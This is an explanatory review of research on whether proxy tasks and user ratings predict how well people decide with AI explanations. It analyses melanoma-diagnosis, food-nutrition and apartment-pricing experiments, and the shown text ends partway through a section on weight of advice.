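# Do proxy tasks and user ratings predict how well people decide with AI explanations?

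## Levels of evaluation and measures of success

Explainable artificial intelligence research develops methods for showing people why a system produced a particular output. Researchers often justify these methods by their use in AI-assisted decisions, in which a person sees a system's recommendation and then makes the final choice. For example, a doctor may read a scan this way, or a judge may see a computed risk of reoffending before ruling on bail. Here, an explanation is whatever the system displays beside its recommendation to convey the reasons for it, such as highlighted words, similar past cases, or a sentence of justification.

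It is difficult to measure directly whether explanations help people make better decisions, so many researchers measure something easier, such as how well people predict the system's output or how much they say they trust the system. Results on these measures may not carry over to decisions.

### One diagnosis, with and without reasons

Melanoma causes most skin-cancer deaths and is hard to tell from a harmless mole in its early stages. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, asked 116 clinicians to diagnose magnified photographs of skin lesions in three phases. In the first phase, the clinicians had no help. In the second, they saw the AI's diagnosis, melanoma or mole, without reasons. In the third, they also saw a text naming features that dermatologists look for, such as grey patterns or thick branched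 lines, and outlines on the photograph showing where the AI had detected them.

A clinician given only a recommendation can do little except weigh it against their own judgement. An explanation gives them something to check. If the system has outlined a patch and labelled it a grey pattern, a dermatologist can look at the patch and judge whether the pattern is there. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) describe the hope that people will learn when to trust a suggestion and when to be sceptical of it.

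The clinicians' average balanced accuracy (the mean of their accuracy on melanomas and their accuracy on moles) was 66.2% unaided, 72.3% with the system's diagnosis and 73.2% with the diagnosis and its reasons. The gain from adding the reasons was too small to distinguish from chance. Yet compared with the diagnosis alone, the reasons raised the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the system by about 18%, so a researcher who had collected only these ratings would have reported a clear success.

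### Three levels of evaluation

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) sorted evaluations into three levels by who takes part and what they do. Researchers still use their vocabulary.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with their intended users, on the task the explanations are for. Doshi-Velez and Kim also include experts doing a shortened or partial version of their task. The melanoma study fits this second description better, since the clinicians judged photographs without a patient present. This level of evaluation gives the most direct evidence but costs the most, because experts are scarce and their time is expensive.

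Human-grounded evaluation uses real people but a simplified task. The participants are often laypeople, so researchers can recruit more of them for less money. A simplified task also lets researchers vary one factor, such as time pressure, while holding the others constant. Doshi-Velez and Kim set the condition that the simplified task should keep the essence of the real one.

Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people, so it needs no ethics approval. The researcher computes a score that stands in for the quality of the explanation. Chanda and colleagues also ran such a test. They scrambled the pixels that an attribution map marked as important and measured how much the system's output changed. A large change indicates that the marked pixels mattered to the model. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought these tests most appropriate for kinds of model that experiments with people had already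 validated, though they also allowed them for immature methods and for cases where human experiments would be unethical.

The value of a computed score depends on whether it tracks how people do on a simplified task, and the value of the simplified task depends on whether it tracks how the intended users do on the real one. Doshi-Velez and Kim listed both links among the field's open problems, including the question of which features of a real task a simplified one has to preserve. Five years later, *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which Doshi-Velez co-authored, still called that question open.

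Most machine-learning researchers have meanwhile evaluated explanations without users. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Researchers claimed to have tested faithfulness, the agreement between an explanation and the model's actual behaviour, in 56% of the papers, but only 11% included a user study. These figures are rough, since the team checked only 25 of the language model's answers against their own reading and found 88% agreement. The figures also leave out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

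### Simulation tasks and ratings

The usual proxy task at the human-grounded level is forward simulation, in which a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts what the model will output, whether or not that output is correct. In the melanoma case, the question would change from "is this a melanoma?" to "will the system call this a melanoma?", and a participant would score a point for predicting one of the system's mistakes.

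It is easy to design this task badly. Some explanations contain the answer. LIME, a popular method that lists the features with the most weight in a single prediction, can come with the model's predicted probability. And when a model is usually right, anyone who knows the subject can predict its output by answering the question themselves. If the model is right on 90% of cases, an expert who answers every question correctly will score 90% without knowing anything about the model. To avoid both problems, Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested people on different inputs from the ones they had explained and balanced the test items between the model's correct and incorrect outputs. They also had each participant predict the model's outputs before and after seeing explanations, to measure the gain.

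Counterfactual simulation tests whether people can tell how a model's output would change. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's version, the person receives an input, the model's output and an explanation, and must say what would have to be different for the model to output something else. Hase and Bansal instead showed participants an input that had already been edited and had them predict the new output, which is easier to run at scale than collecting edits from participants. Both versions are in current use under the same name. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), participants change an attribute to flip the prediction, while *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies the prediction version to explanations of language models.

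The other cheap option is to ask people what they think of the explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim included a simple version, in which participants see two explanations and pick the better one. Most researchers use rating scales. In the nutrition experiments from *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), which the next section describes, participants rated their agreement with statements such as "I trust this AI to assess the fat content of food". Other items covered whether the AI had helped and whether participants understood how it reached its recommendation. Participants also rated mental demand and chose which of two AIs they preferred.

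Simulation tasks and ratings simplify evaluation in different ways. A simulation task replaces the decision with another activity, while a rating replaces the performance score with the person's opinion. Researchers can collect ratings during real decisions, as the melanoma study did, as easily as during simplified ones. This leaves two separate claims to test: that performance on the substitute task predicts performance on the decision, and that people's opinions predict their performance.

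### Beating the person, beating both

Let H be the accuracy of the person alone, A the accuracy of the AI alone, and T the accuracy of the "team", meaning the person deciding with the AI's advice. Augmentation is the weaker standard:

T > H

Complementary performance is the stronger one:

T > max(H, A)

The meta-analysis *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls the stronger standard "synergy". *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) defines the same condition in terms of error, requiring the team's loss to be lower than that of either the human or the AI alone.

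People working with AI often meet one standard but not the other. In one of the earlier explanation experiments that Bansal and colleagues tabulated, crowd workers tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. Alone they were right 51.1% of the time, barely better than chance. With the AI's help they reached 74.6%, an augmentation of 23.5 points. But the AI alone scored 87.0%, so the workers would have gained another 12.4 points by accepting its every recommendation.

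Augmentation is therefore a weak test when the AI performs better than the person. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that a person can pass it by always following the advice, which leaves no clear reason to involve a person unless law or ethics requires one. Complementary performance is a stricter test because the pair must do better than either partner alone. Suppose a person and an AI each get 80 of 100 cases right. If they fail on the same 20, choosing between their answers can never do better than 80. If they fail on different cases, a person who always chose the right answer would get all 100. Choosing can therefore help only when one of the two is wrong and the other is right, and the person has to recognise which is which. On average, people with AI do better than people alone but worse than the better of the two partners, according to *AutoAnalysis* (2026),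 an October 2026 update of the meta-analysis.

Complementary performance is a limited measure of success. Ferrario and colleagues note that a team that performs poorly can achieve it if the person and the AI each perform even worse alone. The measure also does not account for the size of the gain or the time and effort it took, and nobody can compute it until the true answers are known.

Overreliance is accepting the AI's recommendation when it is wrong. In the melanoma study, clinicians agreed with the system's mistakes 63% of the time when they saw only the diagnosis and 67.9% when they also saw the reasons, a difference that could be due to chance. Some clinicians would have made the same mistakes unaided, so a stricter measure also needs each person's answer before seeing the advice. Ferrario and colleagues describe appropriate reliance as changing that first answer when it was wrong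 and the AI is right, and keeping it when it was right and the AI is wrong.

A little algebra shows why accuracy alone can conceal the problem. Take a yes-or-no decision and an AI that is right with probability A. Let p be the share of its correct recommendations that the person accepts, and q the share of its wrong ones. Then

T = A·p + (1 − A)·(1 − q)

If an explanation is merely persuasive and raises p and q by the same amount d, team accuracy changes by (2A − 1)·d. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, raising acceptance by ten points raises accuracy by five points, although the person has become no better at telling good advice from bad. Persuasion can therefore produce augmentation, but when acceptance reaches 100%, T equals A, so the team does no better than the AI. In experiments by Bansal and colleagues with an AI about as accurate as the participants, explanations made people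 more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct.

### The advice-only baseline

To isolate what an explanation contributes, a researcher has to compare it with a condition in which people see the same recommendation and no explanation. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, clinicians' accuracy rose from 66.2% without AI to 73.2% with explainable AI, but about six of those seven points came in the middle phase, when clinicians saw the AI's diagnosis without an explanation. Without that phase, the reported gain would have been accurate but misleading, because readers could have attributed all of it to the explanations.

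*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) defines this comparison formally. Let B be the expected score of people who see the case, the AI's prediction and the explanation, and B₀ the expected score of people who see only the case and the prediction. People are assigned to the two conditions at random. The behavioural value of the explanation is B − B₀, which can be negative. The score can measure something other than accuracy. In the paper's example, a doctor chooses whether to order an invasive biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if it finds disease and 0 if it doesn't, and not ordering one scores a fixed value between 0 and 1. The doctor should therefore order a biopsy only when the chance of disease exceeds that value.

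The two conditions should differ only in the explanation, which is hard to achieve. In the melanoma study, the last phase also displayed the system's confidence, unlike the middle phase, and every clinician went through the phases in the same order. The remaining 0.9 points therefore combine the effects of the explanations, the confidence display and practice. Bansal and colleagues avoided the confidence problem by displaying confidence in the baseline too. This baseline is harder to beat, but it is fair because a confidence figure is much easier to provide than an explanation.

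The comparison sometimes favors explanations. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller et al., 2025), a follow-up with 76 dermatologists, reports accuracy of 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone and 82.7% when the AI also gave reasons, a statistically significant difference. Here too the order was fixed, and the dermatologists were seeing the same photographs for the second time when they got the reasons.

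### What it means for a proxy to predict a decision

The claim that a proxy task predicts the real decision can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

Prediction can mean that the proxy task and the decision task rank two explanation designs in the same order. A developer choosing between highlighted words and similar examples needs only this. A controlled experiment can test it by running both designs through both tasks, with enough participants to detect a difference in each task, and it needs no condition without explanations. Buçinca and colleagues took this approach. Its weakness is that one pair of explanations gives only one observation, and a proxy unrelated to the decision would still rank the pair in the same order about half the time. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) asked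 a similar question one level down, checking whether a software agent did well with the same explanations as people.

Predicting decisions can also mean that the proxy task and the decision task agree on whether explanations help at all. A hospital deciding whether to display explanations needs to know this. Ranking two designs is not enough, because the better one may still be worse than no explanation. To test for agreement, the decision task needs a condition with AI advice but no explanations, and the proxy task needs one where people make predictions without explanations. Buçinca and colleagues included such a condition only in the decision task, while Hase and Bansal included one in the proxy task but ran no decision task.

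Finally, it can mean that proxy scores correlate with decision scores across many designs. Anyone who wants to screen dozens of new methods cheaply relies on this. One experiment with two designs cannot test it, since a line through two points always fits perfectly. A correlation across participants cannot test it either, because it would show that people who predict the AI well also decide well, not that designs that help with one help with the other. A direct test would need something like the table that Doshi-Velez and Kim imagined in 2017, with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns and measured performance in every cell, plus a matching table of proxy scores. They warned that their table would be expensive, because each cell requires an evaluation in a real application. A meta-analysis can approximate this test by pooling studies that measured both, but the studies will also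 differ in their tasks, participants and AI systems, and any of these differences could produce or hide a correlation.

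## A proxy task and a real decision compared: the nutrition experiments

Buçinca and colleagues at Harvard tested the same explanations in a proxy task and a decision task, both using photographs of food. In one online experiment, people predicted what an AI would say about the fat content of a meal. In another, different people judged the fat content themselves with the AI's advice. The researchers suspected that results from the first experiment might not predict results from the second, and that people's ratings of an explanation might not predict how well they made decisions with it.

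The researchers chose nutrition because laypeople can judge a plate of food without training and might use such a system. They could therefore treat ordinary online workers as the system's intended users and class the decision task as application-grounded evaluation.

### The same plates, two questions

Both experiments used the same 24 photographs. For each plate, the question was whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients. The researchers simulated the AI and set it to be right on 18 of the 24 plates, or 75%. Its six errors came at the same points for every participant, three in each half of the session, but the plates with errors varied.

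The researchers tested two kinds of explanation. One kind, which they called inductive because the person has to work out a general pattern from particular cases, showed four photographs of other plates that the AI classed as similar. The other kind, which they called deductive because the person draws a conclusion from stated facts, listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised. Everyone who got explanations saw examples in one half of the session and ingredient lists in the other, in random order. In the questionnaires, the researchers treated the two halves as two different AIs.

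Either kind of explanation could expose a mistake by the AI. One ingredient list included avocado and bacon, though the plate held apples and beets. In another case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and a participant could notice the error by comparing the plate with the four examples.

In the proxy task, a forward simulation, participants saw the plate, its true fat percentage and an explanation, then answered "What will the AI decide?" The researchers gave them the true percentage so that the score would measure their understanding of the AI, not their knowledge of food. They recruited 200 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and analysed the responses of 183 after excluding those who failed commonsense questions, such as what colour the sky is.

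In the decision task, participants judged the plate themselves, without being given the true percentage. After similar exclusions, 102 people remained. Of these, 18 had no AI, 19 saw the AI's recommendation without an explanation (the advice-only baseline), and 65 saw the recommendation with both kinds of explanation.

### Opposite preferences

People correctly predicted the AI's answer 64% of the time with both kinds of explanation, but they preferred the examples. Their trust in the AI averaged 3.55 out of 5 with examples and 3.40 with ingredient lists, and 62% said they would rather use the AI with examples if they had to judge fat content. They also found the ingredient lists slightly more demanding.

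In the decision task, people without the AI's advice were right 46% of the time, a little worse than guessing on a yes-or-no question. Those who saw only the recommendation were right 68% of the time, and those who also saw explanations were right 74% of the time. This time, 63% of people preferred the AI that gave ingredient lists, and 68% found it more helpful. But when the AI was wrong, people were right more often with examples than with ingredient lists.

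| Measure | Predicting the AI (183 people) | Deciding with the AI (65 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust, out of 5 | Examples 3.55, lists 3.40 | Examples 3.44, lists 3.68 |
| AI that more people trusted | Examples (58%) | Lists (65%) |
| AI that more people preferred | Examples (62%) | Lists (63%) |
| Overall accuracy | Examples 0.64, lists 0.64 | No significant difference |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Examples 0.40, lists 0.41 | Examples 0.63, lists 0.48 |

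In the last row, the proxy score counts predicting the AI's mistake, while the decision score counts avoiding it.

The ratings reversed between the two tasks, but overall accuracy was tied in the proxy task and statistically indistinguishable in the decision task. Someone using the forward simulation scores to predict overall decision accuracy would therefore have correctly predicted no difference. The scores failed to predict only the difference in accuracy when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that the contrast was less pronounced in performance than in ratings, although their abstract states more broadly that the proxy evaluations did not predict the decision evaluations.

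The table also shows that proxy-task participants preferred the examples, the design that later better protected people from the AI's mistakes, while people making real decisions preferred the ingredient lists. With only one pair of designs, the match between proxy-task preferences and later performance could easily be luck. But the experiments still give stronger evidence against trusting preferences collected during decisions than against trusting those collected during proxy tasks.

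### How the average hides the errors

Accuracy when the AI was right was 0.78 with examples and 0.81 with ingredient lists, a difference small enough to be chance. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 0.63 and 0.48. If e is the share of cases that the AI gets wrong, overall accuracy with each design is

T(examples) = 0.78·(1 − e) + 0.63·e = 0.78 − 0.15e

T(lists) = 0.81·(1 − e) + 0.48·e = 0.81 − 0.33e

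With e at 0.25, as in the experiment, these come to about 74.3% and 72.8%, a difference of 1.5 points. The gap is 15 points on the AI's errors, but these make up only a quarter of the cases, so they contribute 3.75 points to the overall difference. The small advantage of the lists on the other three quarters subtracts 2.25.

The difference looks even smaller when counted in questions. Each half of the session had twelve questions, three of them with wrong advice. On those three, people averaged 1.89 correct answers with examples and 1.44 with lists. On the nine questions with correct advice, they averaged 7.02 with examples and 7.29 with lists. In total, they averaged 8.91 correct answers with examples and 8.73 with lists, a difference of 0.18 questions.

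The two designs give equal accuracy when 0.78 − 0.15e = 0.81 − 0.33e, so e is 0.03/0.18, or about 17%. People would do better overall with examples if the AI erred more often than that, and with ingredient lists if it erred less often. If the AI erred on 5% of cases, accuracy would be about 77% with examples and 79% with lists, even though people with lists would accept far more of its mistakes.

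This break-even point is only a rough guide because it depends heavily on the three-point difference when the AI's advice is correct. If the true difference is zero, examples are better at any error rate, and if it is six points, the break-even point rises to about 29%. The calculation also assumes that all mistakes are equally serious and that people would respond to a more accurate AI as they did to this one.

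On a yes-or-no question, a person who answers wrongly when the AI is wrong has agreed with it, so the same figures also give acceptance rates. With examples, people accepted 78% of the correct recommendations and 37% of the wrong ones, a gap of 41 points. With ingredient lists, they accepted 81% of the correct ones and 52% of the wrong ones, a gap of 29 points. People therefore told good advice from bad better when they saw examples.

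It is less clear how either design compares with no explanation on overreliance, because the paper gives only overall accuracy, 0.68, for the advice-only group. People could have reached that score by accepting 80% of the correct advice and 68% of the wrong advice, or 74% of the correct advice and 50% of the wrong advice. In the first case, both kinds of explanation would have reduced overreliance. In the second, examples would have reduced it and ingredient lists would have slightly increased it.

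### Eleven people thinking aloud

Buçinca and colleagues brought 11 people, mostly graduate students, into the lab to find out why preferences had not matched performance. The participants did the decision task with both kinds of explanation while thinking aloud, then had a short interview.

Eight of these 11 people preferred the examples to the ingredient lists, nine said they trusted the examples more, and ten found them easier to understand. The researchers had expected them to favour the ingredient lists, as the online participants had when making the same decisions. One participant took the similar pictures as a sign that the AI "had data backing it up". Another preferred the ingredient lists, reasoning that an AI that had correctly recognised steak probably knew more about its fat content than they did.

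These preferences matched the proxy task results. The researchers suspect that talking through each decision made people attend more closely to the explanations, as the proxy task does. This is plausible, but the lab participants differed from the online workers in other ways too. They were young, mostly in graduate school, and sitting with a researcher. The group was also tiny. If people had no preference, eight or more out of 11 would still pick the examples about 11% of the time.

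In the lab, participants agreed with wrong recommendations more often when they saw examples, even though many said the examples made the AI's errors easier to spot. Online participants had agreed with wrong recommendations less often when they saw examples. Some lab participants did not notice that the plate differed from the four pictures beside it, and others thought it was similar enough. The researchers give no figures for this, but it is a reason not to conclude that examples generally protect people from an AI's mistakes.

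Participants' trust in later recommendations fell much more after a mistake that seemed inconsistent with the AI's other mistakes than after one that seemed reasonable for an AI to make. One participant could not see why an AI that had recognised other desserts had failed to recognise another. How often people accept an AI's recommendations therefore probably depends on which mistakes they have seen as well as how many. This is another reason to doubt that the acceptance rates in the break-even calculation would apply to a different system.

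### How well the reversal holds up

Buçinca and colleagues tested the preferences within each experiment but not the difference between the two experiments. The published percentages allow a rough check. Of the participants, 62% preferred the examples in the proxy task and 37% did in the decision task. The gap is 25 points with a standard error of about seven, so chance probably doesn't explain it. The researchers also repeated both experiments with an almost identical setup. They report in one sentence, without numbers, that the same main results were significant, so readers cannot tell how large the effects were the second time.

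The cause of the reversal is less certain. The two experiments used separate groups of workers, without random assignment between them. The proxy task paid $2 and took seven minutes on average, or about $17 an hour, whereas the decision task paid $5 and took ten minutes, or $30 an hour. This difference in pay could have attracted different workers or changed how hard they tried. The proxy task also displayed the true fat content, which the decision task did not, and its explanations left out the AI's recommendation. The question about preference was hypothetical in the proxy task, since participants had not yet used the AI to judge any food.

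The researchers suggest that people must study the explanations to predict an AI but can skip them when making a decision, which would explain why the more demanding design performs differently in the two tasks. The timings don't support this, since people spent longer on the decision task, though higher pay and different questionnaires could explain the extra time.

Participants could also do well on the proxy task without using the explanations. They knew the true fat content, and the AI was right on 75% of the plates, so someone who always assumed that the AI was right would have scored 75%, well above the participants' average of 64%. Their scores imply that even when the AI was right, they predicted its answer only about 72% of the time. Either the explanations misled people or many participants answered carelessly, and careless answers would shrink the difference between any two designs'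 scores. Balancing the AI's correct and incorrect answers, as Hase and Bansal did, would have removed the advantage of assuming that the AI was right.

The experiments also compared only two designs, examples shown as pictures and ingredient lists shown as text. These differed in the style of reasoning they called for, but also in how much information they gave, how much effort they took to use and how visible they made a mistake. The experiments cannot separate the effects of these differences, so they do not show that inductive explanations in general help people catch errors.

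### Whether explanations improved decisions

Accuracy was higher with explanations than with advice alone (0.74 versus 0.68), and the paper reports the difference as significant (p = .02). But the test appears to treat repeated answers from one person as independent. Its 2,014 degrees of freedom are two fewer than the total number of answers (84 people × 24 questions = 2,016).

Answers from one person tend to resemble each other, because some people know more about food or pay more attention. A standard correction multiplies the variance by

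1 + (24 − 1)·ρ

where ρ is the share of the variation in answers that comes from stable differences between people. If ρ were 0.05, the multiplier would be 2.15, and the test statistic would fall from 5.10 to about 2.4. With 84 people, that corresponds to a p-value of roughly .13. The result stops being significant once ρ exceeds about 0.013. It would take only small differences between participants to reach that, so the six-point gain is a promising estimate from a small comparison, with just 19 people in the advice-only group.

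Other results are safer. The difference between having AI advice and having none is so large that it would hold for any value of ρ. The difference between examples and ingredient lists when the AI was wrong comes from a test that used the person as the unit of analysis, with 65 people who each used both designs.

Taken at face value, the people with explanations achieved augmentation but not complementary performance, since they scored 0.74 and the AI alone scored 0.75. The experiment set the AI's error rate at 25%, and a slightly higher rate could change this result. By the formulas above, people with examples would outperform the AI if it erred on more than about 26% of cases, and people with ingredient lists would do so if it erred on more than about 28%.

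The setup also gave explanations a good chance to help. The simulated AI made mistakes because it misrecognised food, and the explanations could show this. There were only two possible answers, so anyone who saw that the AI had confused apples with avocados had good reason to choose the other one. This may be why people with examples were right on 63% of the plates where the AI was wrong, while people with no AI were right on only 46% of plates. A real system can fail for reasons that its explanation does not reveal, and real decisions often have more than two options.

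### Later uses of the task

Researchers have reused the nutrition setting several times, mostly to study other questions. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) made the right decision harder to guess. Participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate on a plate, from about ten choices, and replace it with a low-carbohydrate ingredient that had a similar flavour. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022), participants compared two meals and said which contained more of a given nutrient. The researchers chose actual decisions over proxy tasks to make their results informative, and cited earlier work for the distinction. *Engaging with AI* (2025) used meals for people with diabetes. Its prompts asked an AI model to compare two photographed meals and pick the better one for controlling blood sugar.

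None of these repeated the comparison between predicting and deciding. The largest dataset on the proxy task may be from *Test your food intelligence*, a public version for volunteers on Lab in the Wild. In it, people predict the decisions of two AIs on 12 questions each. Its page lists 6,807 completions, compared with 183 in the original experiment, but the results appear to be unpublished. A later version on Lab in the Wild uses the fat-content decision to study how people respond to AI voice assistants with different accents.

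### Examples and rules in other decisions

The closest independent parallel is *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021), a Dutch study in which healthy people imagined that they had type 1 diabetes and chose an insulin dose with a computer's advice. Rule-based explanations gave the conditions behind the advice. For example, the computer advised a lower dose because the temperature was below 10 degrees, and would have advised a normal dose above 30 degrees. Example-based explanations described a similar past day when the same advice had proved correct, and a different day when other advice had proved correct.

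One experiment tested how well 45 people understood the system. After 18 practice cases, they predicted its advice in 30 new situations and picked the factor that had determined that advice. In the other experiment, which tested the decisions of 45 different people, the system was right two-thirds of the time, and participants learned during practice that it could be wrong.

Neither rules nor examples significantly improved people's predictions of the advice. Rules made people much better at picking the deciding factor, but the accuracy of their decisions did not differ significantly between rules, examples and no explanation. People followed the advice more often with either kind of explanation than with none, whether or not the advice was correct.

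This supports the general claim of Buçinca and colleagues in a way their own experiments could not, because a measure of understanding favoured one design but the decision experiment found no matching gain in accuracy. With about 15 people per condition, though, the decision experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. The system was also always right in the first experiment and often wrong in the second, so the tasks differed in more than the question participants answered.

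Later research gives less support to the finding that examples help people catch errors. In *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions* (2023), Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues tested inductive explanations, deductive explanations, and a third kind that highlights the parts of the input that mattered most. In the study, 659 people identified a handwritten digit and 665 judged whether a review was positive or negative. Everyone saw the AI's prediction, with one kind of explanation or none.

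Examples were the most persuasive kind of explanation, including when the AI was wrong. They lowered accuracy most clearly on digits where the AI was confident but mistaken. With examples, the odds that a person answered these correctly were about one-eighth of the odds with no explanation. On the reviews, the kind of explanation made no significant difference to accuracy.

The conflict with the nutrition result probably comes from what the examples look like when the AI is wrong. If an AI mistakes churros for sweet potato fries, it shows plates of fries, and a person can see that they are a different food. But if it reads an untidy 4 as a 9, the other 9s it shows may look very much like the digit in question and so support the wrong answer. Cau and colleagues also suggest that showing similar cases from the predicted class is convincing even when the prediction is wrong. This seems to have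 happened to the people in the nutrition lab who thought a misidentified plate was close enough to its four neighbours.

The two tasks also differ in how well people can do them alone. Most people can read digits, but the unaided participants in the nutrition experiment were guessing. Cau and colleagues describe their own tasks as easy for people and warn that results may differ for harder decisions. They also class their work as human-grounded, meaning that it tests people on simplified tasks, although their participants, like those in the nutrition experiment, were laypeople making the decision themselves. By that standard, the "actual" task in the nutrition experiments is also simplified, because participants judged photographs for a flat fee, with a simulated AI and no consequences for their own diet.

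Other comparisons suggest the same. In *Supporting High-Uncertainty Decisions through AI and Logic-Style Explanations* (2023), Cau, Hauptmann, Spano and Tintarev tested the same three kinds of explanation on non-experts trading stocks and concluded that designers should choose among them based on the task and the data. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), Casolin, Salim and Newell found that the effects of examples and highlighted features on reliance varied with the person's own performance and the complexity of the task. If the better design changes from one decision to another, a proxy task that always ranks two designs the same way will be wrong for some decisions.

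Researchers still use forward simulation, sometimes with a more modest claim. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), a preregistered experiment, mainly measures how often people correctly predict an AI's decisions over 20 test trials. It acknowledges that better scores may not lead to better decisions, but treats prediction as a minimal requirement, because explanations that cannot help people predict an AI under controlled conditions are unlikely to help them decide. The nutrition experiments do not settle that claim. People given explanations predicted the AI less accurately than they would have by assuming it was always right, yet a separate group seems to have made better decisions with much the same explanations. The proxy task had no group without explanations, so we cannot tell whether the explanations helped people predict the AI.

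## Predicting a model versus deciding well with it

In the nutrition experiments, different people did the proxy task and the decision task, so differences between the two groups could explain part of the contrast. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018; final version 2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues had the same people do both. They ran four experiments and preregistered their hypotheses before collecting data. A total of 3,800 online workers estimated apartment prices with the help of a statistical model. In the first two experiments, participants predicted the model's price for each apartment before estimating the real price.

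### One model, four presentations

Participants saw eight features of each apartment, from the number of bathrooms to the distance from the subway. The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed number, its coefficient, and adds up the results. The researchers varied two things at random: whether the model used two features or all eight, and whether participants could see the coefficients or only the predicted price. Anyone could work out the two-feature model by hand:

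price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The researchers built the eight-feature model around the same numbers. They then chose apartments for which both models gave the same price to the nearest $100,000, except for one of the twelve test apartments. All four groups therefore received almost identical advice, so any difference in their behaviour had to come from the presentation. The groups with hidden coefficients served as an advice-only baseline, and a fifth group had no model.

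For each test apartment, let m be the model's price, g the participant's guess at that price, u the participant's own estimate and a the actual selling price. The researchers measured

simulation error = |m − g|

deviation from the model = |m − u|

prediction error = |a − u|

On the ten ordinary apartments, a small deviation was a good sign, because the model was more accurate on average than the participants. On the last two, which were designed to mislead people who followed the model, participants were better off departing from it. The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are, so it overprices small apartments with many bathrooms. One of the two was a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, which sold for $649,000 but which the two-feature model priced at $1.19 million. The other was an invented one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which both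 models priced at about $1.5 million.

### Better predictions, similar decisions

People who saw the two-feature model with its coefficients predicted its prices best. Their advantage over the other three groups was about 0.9 standard deviations, calculated from the published test statistics. The second experiment used 750 new people and cut all prices to a tenth to match typical American ones. The advantage there was about 1.0 standard deviations.

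Yet on ordinary apartments they followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model with hidden coefficients. The two groups differed by about 0.06 standard deviations in both experiments, which could easily be due to chance. By comparison, having any model reduced people's prediction error by about one standard deviation.

The simulation scores did identify the worst presentation. People who saw all eight coefficients were the worst at predicting the model, strayed furthest from it, and made the largest pricing errors. The researchers noticed this pattern only after the fact, but it appeared in both experiments. A designer relying on simulation scores would have correctly rejected that presentation but wrongly expected the visible two-feature model to produce better decisions than the remaining two presentations.

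### Missing the model's mistakes

For the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the model's coefficients stayed closer to its inflated price. The published variance tables imply a difference of about $37,000 in the first experiment and $6,700 in the second, where the model's price was $150,000. These differences are small, between 2% and 5% of the model's price, but transparency is supposed to move people away from an inflated price.

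In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants estimated all twelve prices before learning that there was a model, then saw its prices and could revise their own. In an earlier design, participants gave each estimate just before seeing the model's price, but those who could see the two coefficients began to imitate the model, giving estimates close to its prices before seeing them.

In the fourth experiment, 800 people used the two-feature model, with or without visible coefficients, and did not have to predict its prices. For the strange apartments, half of them saw a red warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. The table shows how much less people corrected the model's price for the three-bathroom apartment when they could see the coefficients. These differences are again converted from the test statistics.

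| Experiment | Before the final estimate, participants | Loss of correction, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicted the model's price | 0.19 |
| 2 (prices cut to a tenth) | Predicted the model's price | 0.34 |
| 3 | Made their own estimate, without the model | 0.01 |
| 4, no warning | Saw the model's price | 0.37 |
| 4, with warning | Saw the model's price and a warning | 0.00 |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the loss to information overload. In their view, people busy with coefficients fail to notice an odd layout unless they have already studied the apartment or been warned about the layout. The researchers also suspected that the proxy task did some of the harm. People who had correctly predicted an inflated price still had that figure in front of them when they gave their own estimate, and it may have pulled their estimate upwards. The proxy task cannot be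 the whole explanation, because the loss also occurred in the fourth experiment, which had no prediction step.

Overload is only one of the explanations that fit these results. The visible two-feature model added just three numbers to the screen. If the amount of information caused the problem, eight coefficients should have done more harm than two, but neither of the first two experiments found a significant difference of this kind on the three-bathroom apartment. The coefficients may instead have persuaded people by giving them a reason for the high price. The warning is also hard to interpret, because it asked participants to take the layout into account, which comes close to telling them to correct the price. It also worked less clearly on an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, where the loss was 0.35 standard deviations without the warning and 0.16 with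 it. By a rough calculation, those two losses are not statistically distinguishable.

The third experiment also complicates the finding about following the model. It measured the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the model's price that they moved:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's price − first estimate|

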